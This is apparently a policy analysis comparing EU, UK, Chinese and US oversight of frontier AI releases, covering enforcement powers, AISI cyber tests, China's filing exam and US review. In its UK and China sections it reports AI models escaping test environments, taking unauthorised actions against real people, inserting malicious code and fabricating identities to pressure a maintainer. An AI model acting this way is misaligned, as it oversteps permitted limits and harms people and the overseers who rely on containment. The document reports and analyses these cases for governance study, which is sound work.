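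The Commission's strongest power over a model is in Article 93 of the AI Act. Where "necessary and appropriate", it may request that a developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and it can fine a developer that refuses. A restriction might limit the model to vetted customers. Withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall is meant to bring back what customers already have, which can't work for published weights.

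Under the same article, the Commission may take two lesser measures. It may tell a developer to comply with Article 53 or with Article 54, which requires developers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. It may also require new safeguards, but only if its own evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk.

The clause on compliance doesn't cover Article 55, which contains the heaviest duties. If a company did a careless risk assessment, the Commission apparently couldn't use that clause to order a better one. It would have to evaluate the model and find a serious concern, fine the company, or use its power to restrict or withdraw the model, which doesn't explicitly require a prior evaluation. The most drastic measure therefore has the fewest written conditions, although the Commission would still have to show that it was necessary.

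In practice, a formal request would probably follow extensive discussion. The AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue", in which the company can offer to reduce the risk. The Commission can then make that offer binding and close the case. Under a recital to the Act, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, developers should also have the procedural rights that EU product law gives companies.

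### August 2026, the Digital Omnibus and older models

The duties for developers took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. During that year, the AI Office received information from developers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues about how they handle systemic risk. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, require safeguards and impose fines, as well as the powers over a model's availability.

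In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission played down the change, calling dialogue its "first tool of choice" and keeping its formal powers for cases in which dialogue is not enough. But it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

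It also made it easier for others to report problems. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, also describes a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had asked for one in 2025 because they found existing legal protection inadequate.

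Just before the enforcement date, the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Its delays apply to "high-risk" AI systems, meaning particular uses such as recruitment or medical devices. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for some of these systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

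Developers of frontier models got no such delay. An independent legal guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, finds that the amendments did not roll back any rules already in force, and the duties for general-purpose models had applied for almost a year by then. The Commission's consolidated text marks no changes to the articles on notification, basic duties or withdrawal.

Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. This later deadline applies to DeepSeek's R1, which was released in January 2025.

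The Code also lets a company skip some requirements, including outside evaluation, for a new model that is no more capable and no riskier than a "safe reference model". A model that was on the market before the Code appeared can serve as the reference even if it never went through the full assessment, provided the company knows it well and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. This is a weakness if the older model was never thoroughly tested, but it should matter little at the frontier, where a new model is usually more capable than the last.

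### The case for supervised risk management

A regulator with these powers can deal with a company that is open about being careless. For example, a developer that relied on customers' promises not to build biological weapons would have to explain to the AI Office why those promises make the risk acceptable. If it had no good answer, the Commission could act before anyone was hurt.

The regime also puts the work of justification on the company, which knows the model best. Officials read the company's argument, ask for more samples if the results look odd, and compare its methods with those of its competitors. They don't have to prove from outside that a model is dangerous. The safety chapter's drafters expect this to give the AI Office unique knowledge of how companies manage risk, which it could use in talks with other governments.

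Another advantage is that the standard can rise without a new law. Signatories must keep their frameworks and evaluations at the "state of the art", so a test that was good enough in 2025 may not be in 2027. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter sets a minimum "far beyond current industry practices". Most of the leading Western developers signed it anyway, which suggests they found it workable, though they also knew that otherwise they would have to prove compliance in some other way.

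### Objections and replies

The Code relies heavily on words such as "acceptable" and "appropriate", neither of which gives companies a numerical threshold. The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, which adds little precision. Each company designs its own risk tiers, so two developers could reach opposite conclusions about equally dangerous models. Governor Hochul's complaint that New York's original bill lacked specificity also applies to the Code.

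Defenders of this approach can answer that nobody knows the right numbers yet, and that companies required to give reasons can't rely on vague wording for long. Once the AI Office has seen reports from several developers, it can challenge the one with the loosest tiers. This argument holds only if the office is willing to reject weak justifications. If it accepted every well-written report, the EU's system would be close to California's, but fewer people would be able to read the documents.

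The contents of the report show how heavy the burden is for each model. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, but they warned that hundreds of models could soon pass the compute threshold, many of them well behind the frontier. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or let developers contest the presumption more quickly.

The Code itself eases some of the burden. Companies need not repeat assessments that remain valid, may cover closely related models in one report, and can do less for a model that is no riskier than a safe reference model. Smaller companies may give less detail. The drafters could also build on safety practices that large developers already had, which *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matches with the Code's measures. The paperwork is probably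 tolerable for a company that spends hundreds of millions on training a model, but the drafters' worry seems justified for a small developer that crosses the threshold with a mediocre model.

The most serious doubt is about speed. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but the Commission could not use its powers over these models until two years later. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff at that point. The drafters had called for 100 people in the AI safety unit alone and 200 to implement the Act as a whole. The counts may not cover exactly the same jobs, but the gap is large. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained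 that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

A signatory must run its tests, and stop if the risk is unacceptable, even if the AI Office has not yet read its report. Early notification gives the office a chance to talk to a developer while the model is still in training. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

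A slower procedure can also prevent clumsy decisions. For example, a structured dialogue before the US directive to Anthropic in June 2026 might have revealed that the company could not quickly cut off only foreign users. But if a newly released model were already helping people attack hospitals, the Commission would need to skip the dialogue, and it could do so because Article 93 makes the dialogue optional.

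## Testing by agreement in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no law on releasing frontier models. It relies on the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models with their developers' consent. The rationale is that a government should first learn to examine the technology for itself. It can legislate later, once it knows what a law should require, or not at all if voluntary testing works well enough.

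A minister told a UK parliamentary committee that the government would first build expertise in the public sector, chiefly through AISI, and then regulate quickly wherever things went wrong. The minister doubted that "static forms of regulation" would suit what was coming. California's legislature also wanted to gather evidence before setting detailed standards, but it relies on what companies publish, while Britain wants officials who can run the experiments themselves.

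### What AISI tests and what developers give it

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. Its staff include former employees of OpenAI and Google. In some tests they measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for example by planning laboratory work with a dangerous microbe or breaking into a company's network. In others they attack the model's safeguards. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) describes a session in which four experts tried to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax, then turned to an algorithm of their own when it refused. AISI also studies whether models can manipulate people, sabotage safety research or break out of a closed test environment.

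Developers have often given AISI access to models before launch. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart, now called CAISI, tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. In November 2025, AISI published results from tests of whether an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 would act against the intentions of its developer or users. It signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft covering dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

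For some tests, developers switch off a model's safeguards so that AISI can measure what the model can do rather than how reliably it refuses. Some companies have also let AISI attack the internal systems they use to monitor their own models.

AISI can test a model with open weights without anyone's consent. In 2026 it found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI can use these tests to warn the public, but they come too late to influence the release.

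### Three rounds of cyber tests

AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, drew on two years of evaluations. According to the UK government, models completed under 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 and around 50% in 2025. In 2025 a model completed an expert-level task for the first time.

In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected partners. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level "capture the flag" exercises, in which it had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a protected system. AISI also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first scouting the network to controlling all of it, and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in three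 of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. The model completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

AISI then built harder simulations with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed.

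| Simulation | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | No attempt succeeded |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

These results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. OpenAI's models took the Zero Energy test with their cyber safeguards switched off. The April simulation had no active defenders or security monitoring, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. A well-guarded company might therefore have caught the intruder.

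Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. AISI has warned that low-budget tests can understate risks because models achieve more with more computing power, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

### What AISI can do with a bad result

AISI can tell a developer about a weakness in time to fix it, and the UK government says that companies use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards. AISI can also publish its findings. On 28 September 2026, it announced that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. These attacks insert malicious code into software that other people rely on.

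AISI cannot order a company to fix a problem, delay a launch or withdraw a model, and British law sets no minimum period for tests. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that AISI "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will act when its own safety assessment differs from the government's.

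Ministers can therefore only try to persuade developers. On 12 October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told them in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026): "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." This is only advice in Britain, whereas signatories of the EU Code have promised a regulator that they will do much the same.

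### The promised frontier AI bill

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, which founded AISI, had no short-term plans for binding rules. Labour won the election of July 2024. The King's Speech that month, in which the monarch reads out the government's legislative programme, proposed binding rules but named no AI bill, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. Taylor Wessing's *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech* noted that the background notes didn't list one either.

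The government later told a committee of MPs that it agreed AI needed its own legislation and would "shortly" consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. It also promised to give AISI a basis in law, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The stated aim was to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers rather than make it a regulator.

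No bill followed. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 announced 37 bills but no plan for further regulation of AI, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. One of the bills would temporarily relax existing rules so that businesses could test new AI products.

By the autumn, Britain had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that his government struggled to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Ministers turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament and is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. In October they said they would explore using it against AI systems that escape human control, and look at how companies could report serious incidents and near misses.

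The government may be seeking broad discretion for ministers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Smith (2026) describes a new government clause in the bill that would grant these powers in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical comment piece.

On 18 November the MPs' committee identified ten gaps in British AI safety rules and made recommendations on each. The gaps included the lack of powers to obtain models for testing and to halt a release. The government replied that it would first seek international agreement, using its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

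On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing in a BBC interview. He argued that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, and that Britain could lose access to the newest models if it legislated. His position is hard to reconcile with the clause that Smith describes, unless ministers want a reserve power rather than a requirement to test every model.

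### Existing laws that affect a release

Britain leaves most uses of AI to its existing regulators. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, considers this approach adaptable but finds that many of the regulators lack the money, powers or technical expertise to deal with advanced AI.

Data protection law applies to a developer that trains a model on personal data or handles its users' data. The developer needs a lawful basis and must assess the effects on people before any high-risk processing. The Information Commissioner's Office can order it to stop processing, which could in practice keep a service off the market. But the assessment concerns people's rights over their data, so a model that could help someone make a weapon could still pass it.

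The Online Safety Act 2023 covers search engines and services on which users share content. Providers must assess and reduce the risk of illegal material, and the media regulator Ofcom can fine them. A chatbot that searches the web or lets users share its output can fall under the act, but a model that a company sells to other businesses as a component generally does not.

Competition, consumer and financial regulators can also act against particular products or companies. None of these laws requires a developer to test a model for catastrophic risks or show it to the government before release.

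### The case for voluntary testing

AISI can change its tests as fast as the models improve. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the figure to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview and another new model then exceeded that trend. AISI built a harder test than The Last Ones, which could no longer distinguish between the strongest models. If Parliament had written The Last Ones into law in early 2026 as the test a model must not pass, the legal test would have been outdated within months.

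The second argument for voluntary testing is that it preserves trust. Companies have given testers models without safeguards and let them attack their internal monitoring. They might share less with a body that could use the results to fine them, and their lawyers would want to agree the terms of each test in advance. A legal duty could secure a minimum of access but discourage the informal help that makes a test informative. This argument is plausible but hard to prove, because Britain has never made testing compulsory.

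The arrangement has also produced expertise. If Britain does legislate, it will already have scientists who can judge what companies tell them, whereas the EU gained its legal powers before it had many people to evaluate models.

Despite its expertise, AISI made a serious mistake in the summer of 2026. It had given models internet access during a cyber exercise to imitate the tools of a real attacker. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that the company's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reported that AI agents tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to press its maintainer to accept it.

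The AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed the incident and paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, after which most testing could resume around 1 October. AISI's openness supports the argument from trust, but the country's main safeguard was partly suspended for about two months.

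### When a developer says no

Critics object that a company can refuse AISI access to a model, or grant access and then release the model regardless of what AISI finds. Companies have refused access more than once. In 2024, MPs expressed concern about reports that some developers had not kept their 2023 promises to give access.

In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations without first giving it to AISI. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access.

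The reason, as Stan (2026) soon reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, was that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official explained that the developers were "American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. On 22 September the two companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, reportedly without giving AISI access.

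By 11 October the US government had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph story carried by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. If these included the September models, the tests began after their public release.

A British law might not have prevented this. Anthropic and OpenAI would have faced a British legal duty that conflicted with a request from their own government, and they could have avoided the conflict by launching later in Britain or not at all, as Reynolds fears. But Britain lost early access in September without such a law, so avoiding legislation does not secure access either. The EU's experience also weakens his argument, because most leading Western developers signed its Code and still sell there, though the EU is a much larger market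 than Britain.

Parliament could also require access without giving AISI a veto. The MPs' committee lists the power to obtain models and the power to stop a release as separate gaps, and the first would burden a company much less. An unnamed research group wants a dedicated regulator with both powers, able to compel access for testing and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*.

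## Filing and security assessment in China

In mainland China, a company may not open a chatbot to the public until the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has accepted its filing, whereas a developer in Britain can release a model over AISI's objections. The argument for reviewing a service before launch is that it can reach millions of people on its first day. The CAC regularly publishes lists of the services that have passed. These lists held 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

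### What the Interim Measures require

The binding rules are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the CAC and six other central government departments issued in July and which took effect on 15 August. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including through an API. Organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt, so a bank can give its staff an unfiled model and a developer can use one internally indefinitely. The Measures also don't mention publishing a model's weights without running a public service.

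Article 17 of the Measures applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures do not define this phrase, but a chatbot that answers anyone's questions about current affairs would seem to fit it easily. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under an older regulation on recommendation algorithms, which decide, for instance, which video a person sees next.

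Article 17 does not explicitly require filing before launch, set a time limit for officials or list grounds for refusal. Article 23 deals with administrative permits separately, so a filing is not formally a licence. In practice the difference is small, because the CAC requires services already online to display their model's name and filing number, and a service that launched before its filing was accepted would have no number to display.

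The Measures also require providers to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of national values. Providers must not generate material that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, promotes terrorism or obscenity, or spreads false and harmful information. Other clauses deal with discrimination, intellectual property and privacy.

### Preparing the data and the paperwork

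*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, is the main guide for a Chinese company that has trained a language model and wants to offer it to the public as a chatbot. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the standard, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means that it is recommended rather than mandatory, but its introduction lists support for filing among its purposes, so an applicant would be unwise to ignore it. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped to draft it, alongside universities and a research institute of the police ministry.

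The company starts with its training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website, it takes a random sample, and it may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It checks again after collection and filters the remaining data before training.

The standard's appendix on assessment methods shows which records an assessor would want to see. They include:

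- the checks on each data source, before and after collection;
- licences for open datasets, contracts for purchased data and logs for data the company gathered itself;
- people's consent to the use of their personal information;
- the rules, training and test results of the workers who label data;
- evidence of how the company made the model safer during training;
- security audits, and searches for backdoors that could let an attacker control the model;
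- the user agreement and the channels for complaints.

Under the Interim Measures, officials who later inspect a service can also ask the company to explain where its data came from and how its algorithm works.

### The test questions and pass marks

The company then writes the questions on which its model must be tested. It needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions that might draw out unacceptable content, covering 31 listed risks. It also needs a bank of 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of 500 that it should answer. The company needs to update all three banks at least once a month.

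| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers, checked by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
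| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

Two details make the exam harder to cheat on. The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing, so a company apparently can't reach 90% by adding a filter that deletes bad answers. It also can't train the model to avoid every sensitive subject, because the questions the model should answer include at least 20 each on China's political system, beliefs, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", and its answers must be acceptable.

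Each pass mark applies to the sample as a whole, so a model can pass even if it fails every question on a serious risk such as terrorism. The main bank can contain as few as 50 questions on such a risk. If it holds 2,000 in all, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them, and failing them all would lower the model's score by 2.5 percentage points. The model might also pass the refusal test. With the minimum of 20 terrorism questions in a bank of 500, a sample of 300 would include about 12, and the model is allowed to answer up to 15 questions it should refuse.

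### From application to filing number

The company applies through the CAC's local office, which in Beijing runs a telephone line for advice and applications. The national CAC then works with other departments to complete the filing. Beijing officials reported in February 2026 that one-to-one guidance for applicants had cut the average time to two months (GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026)). Other cities may take longer, since most have had less practice than Beijing, which had 325 filed services by 28 October, about a quarter of the national total (Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026)). The two-month average may leave out the months a company spends preparing its data and question banks.

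Once the service is open, the company must display its filing number and label AI-generated content. If it finds illegal output, it must stop the output, correct the model and report to the authorities. The standard calls for a new in-house assessment after an "important" update but doesn't define "important", so companies have some freedom to decide which new versions need one, as they do under the US state laws. Extending a service to new devices can also involve another filing. In November 2026 Apple completed a filing to extend Apple Intelligence to its tablets and laptops, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

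A lighter procedure applies to companies that build on a model someone else has filed. If a travel agency adds an assistant to its app that passes customers' questions to the Beijing company's chatbot model, the agency only has to register with the local CAC office and show in the app which model it uses. This spares hundreds of small companies from testing the same model again. The lighter procedure covers applications that call the filed model directly, so an agency that retrained the model first would presumably have to file it separately.

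Registration is growing faster than filing. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 filed services and 435 registered applications at the end of 2025. By 31 October 2026, the CAC had added 497 services and 520 applications, bringing the totals to 1,245 and 955. Few of these can be frontier models, because the procedure applies to customer-service chatbots as well as to the country's most capable model, if the public can use them.

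### Which risks the exam covers

The standard sorts its 31 risks into five groups:

- eight violations of socialist core values, among them subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography and false information;
- nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, sex or age;
- five commercial wrongs, such as revealing trade secrets;
- seven violations of other people's rights, including their health, reputation and privacy;
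- two failings that matter in sensitive services such as medicine and finance, namely seriously inaccurate answers and useless ones.

None of the 31 listed risks mentions biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or the loss of human control over a model. The standard reserves at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others, so the first two groups account for 850 of the 1,130 reserved questions, or three quarters. A company can distribute the 870 questions that are not reserved as it likes. The refusal test and a compulsory library of 10,000 keywords need to cover only the first two groups.

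CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) concludes that the standards reflect the leadership's concern about output the Communist Party finds objectionable. The list supports this conclusion, although its first group also includes terrorism and violence, which many other governments restrict.

An answer containing a recipe for a nerve agent would probably also count as unacceptable in the exam, as content that endangers national security or that another law prohibits. A careful company could add questions about such recipes to its question bank. But the exam only checks a model's answers, and a model that refuses during a test can still be capable of great harm. AISI tests for that capability, but the Chinese standard contains no comparable test. Its technical security rules, such as those on backdoors and malicious inputs, mainly protect the model and its users from attackers,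 and don't measure how much the model could help an attacker.

### Frontier risk in newer rules and guidance

Chinese officials have written about loss of control over AI for years, mostly in guidance documents. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the idea to the AI Safety Governance Framework, published under the CAC's guidance in September 2024. The framework did not rule out a future AI gathering resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. Version 2.0, published a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle.

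Version 2.0 also gives more practical advice than the first. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* counts more than 30 measures, sorted by stage. For example, developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model and should check outside tools for vulnerabilities before deployment.

Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. According to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026), this version covers open-source models and AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In the same month, the newsletter *AI Safety in China* (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026) reported that the regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and the misuse of AI in biology, the risks missing from the filing exam. But the frameworks are guidance, and nothing in the Interim Measures makes a filing depend on following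 them.

The CAC and other bodies went a little further in May 2026 with joint guidelines on agents. They call on developers to improve at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour, and they want users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. A standards body has since identified 11 threats from agents and proposed eight new standards (AI Safety in China, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*). Those standards could matter more than the frameworks if the CAC later built them into the filing procedure.

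By July 2026, China was also working on a state-led safety benchmark for large models. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, mentions data leaks and hallucinations (confident false answers) among the concerns behind it. These everyday faults are closer to what the existing exam covers than to what AISI's cyber tests cover.

The latest binding texts have little to do with catastrophic risk. The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, effective 1 January 2026, adding a clause to promote AI safety and development (Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2025), a law firm's bulletin). The clause is general and does not require models to pass a test before release. A much more specific rule on AI companions, in force since July 2026, bans virtual partners for minors and requires parental consent for children under 14.

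| Text | In force or published | Status | What it covers on frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures | August 2023 | Binding | No frontier risk by name |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | November 2025 | Recommended standard, supports filing | None among its 31 risks |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | Binding | General clause on AI safety |
| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | Guidance | Loss of control in operation |
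| Rule on AI companions | July 2026 | Binding | None; protects users, especially minors |
| Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Guidance | Agents and open-source models |

China still has no single national AI law, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted in November. In May the State Council, China's cabinet, and the legislature's standing committee put AI legislation in their plans for the year. The committee's plan commits it only to research and drafting, with a review if circumstances allow.

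On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, promised to speed up the work. He described safety standards for the whole life of an AI system and wanted developers and operators to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities (Phoenix's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026)). A law like this would impose some of the requirements that California and the EU already have. Wang also promised transition periods and sandboxes in which companies could test new products under lighter rules.

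### The case for checking a service first

Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, says in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) that China began with "small, fast, targeted" laws and then moved towards a fuller system. The Interim Measures fit this description. They give equal weight to development and security. They do not cover research until a company seeks to offer a service to the public, so a young company can experiment for years without dealing with the regulator.

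Supporters can also argue that the fixed numbers are fairer to companies than vague standards such as "unreasonable" or "acceptable" risk, because a Chinese applicant knows it needs 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000. The authorities can raise that figure or add a new risk by revising a standard, which is much easier than passing a law.

The procedure has not stopped companies from launching services, either. The CAC accepted 133 services in September and October 2026, more than two a day. This shows that a country can examine many AI services before launch without halting its industry, at least when the examination consists mainly of questions and answers. A serious test for cyber or biological capabilities would take more time and scarcer experts. The CAC's figures don't include rejected or abandoned applications, so they can't show how often the check keeps a bad service off the market.

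The system's greatest strength may be that China could adapt it to test models for dangerous capabilities. An office already receives applications, developers are used to waiting for its decision, and there is a standard to amend. California and Britain would first have to give someone the power to delay a launch. Chinese leaders have shown some interest in these risks. President Xi has called for AI to remain under human control, and the minister of state security warned in September 2026 that American models such as Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. However, a domestic filing rule can't stop foreign attackers from using a foreign model.

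### Criticisms from companies and outside researchers

Chinese companies complain about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and the burden on small firms. Legal scholars at Zhejiang University tried to answer these complaints in a draft AI law published in October 2026, which has no official force, according to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026). The complaints conflict with how defenders of the current system describe it, as light and quick. Registration for applications built on filed models relieves only part of the burden.

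For anyone worried about catastrophic harm, the larger problem is which risks the assessment covers. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got round the restrictions of an AISI test environment. A thousand questions about subversion, discrimination and privacy would not have revealed that ability. The system thus lets officials delay a service but gives them little information about the dangers that frontier laws elsewhere were written to address.

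It is also uncertain how closely companies follow the rules. Editors at CSET, which translated the standard, doubt that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models so fast. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reported that by July 2026 a CAC campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products. Three months later the official lists of filed services and registered applications had only 2,200 entries, so most of those products can never have been listed. Some may not have needed to be, but the campaign suggests that the check before launch misses many non-compliant products.

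Outsiders can't easily judge the results. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021, and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine of the models had results available by launch (China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026)). The companies may have tested many more in private, and the CAC may have seen the results. But the Interim Measures don't require companies to publish their results, and forbid officials to leak trade secrets learned during an assessment. Each service displays only a filing number, so one that scored 99% can look the same to the public as one that barely reached 90%.

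## US federal review of releases since June 2026

No act of Congress requires a company to get federal permission before releasing an AI model, and no federal office takes applications for release as China's internet regulator does. Yet in the summer of 2026 an export-control directive led Anthropic to take its two newest models offline for 18 days, and a request from officials led OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for almost two weeks. Both happened within a month of an executive order under which federal review was supposed to be voluntary.

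### From Mythos Preview to the executive order

Anthropic itself decided to limit Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026. According to Axios, the company thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a wider release. The model's hacking ability also led the government to get involved. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes about ten weeks of work with the White House's cyber and science offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies while the administration developed its policy.

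The government already had a way to examine models before release. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, had announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions with weakened or missing safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified facilities.

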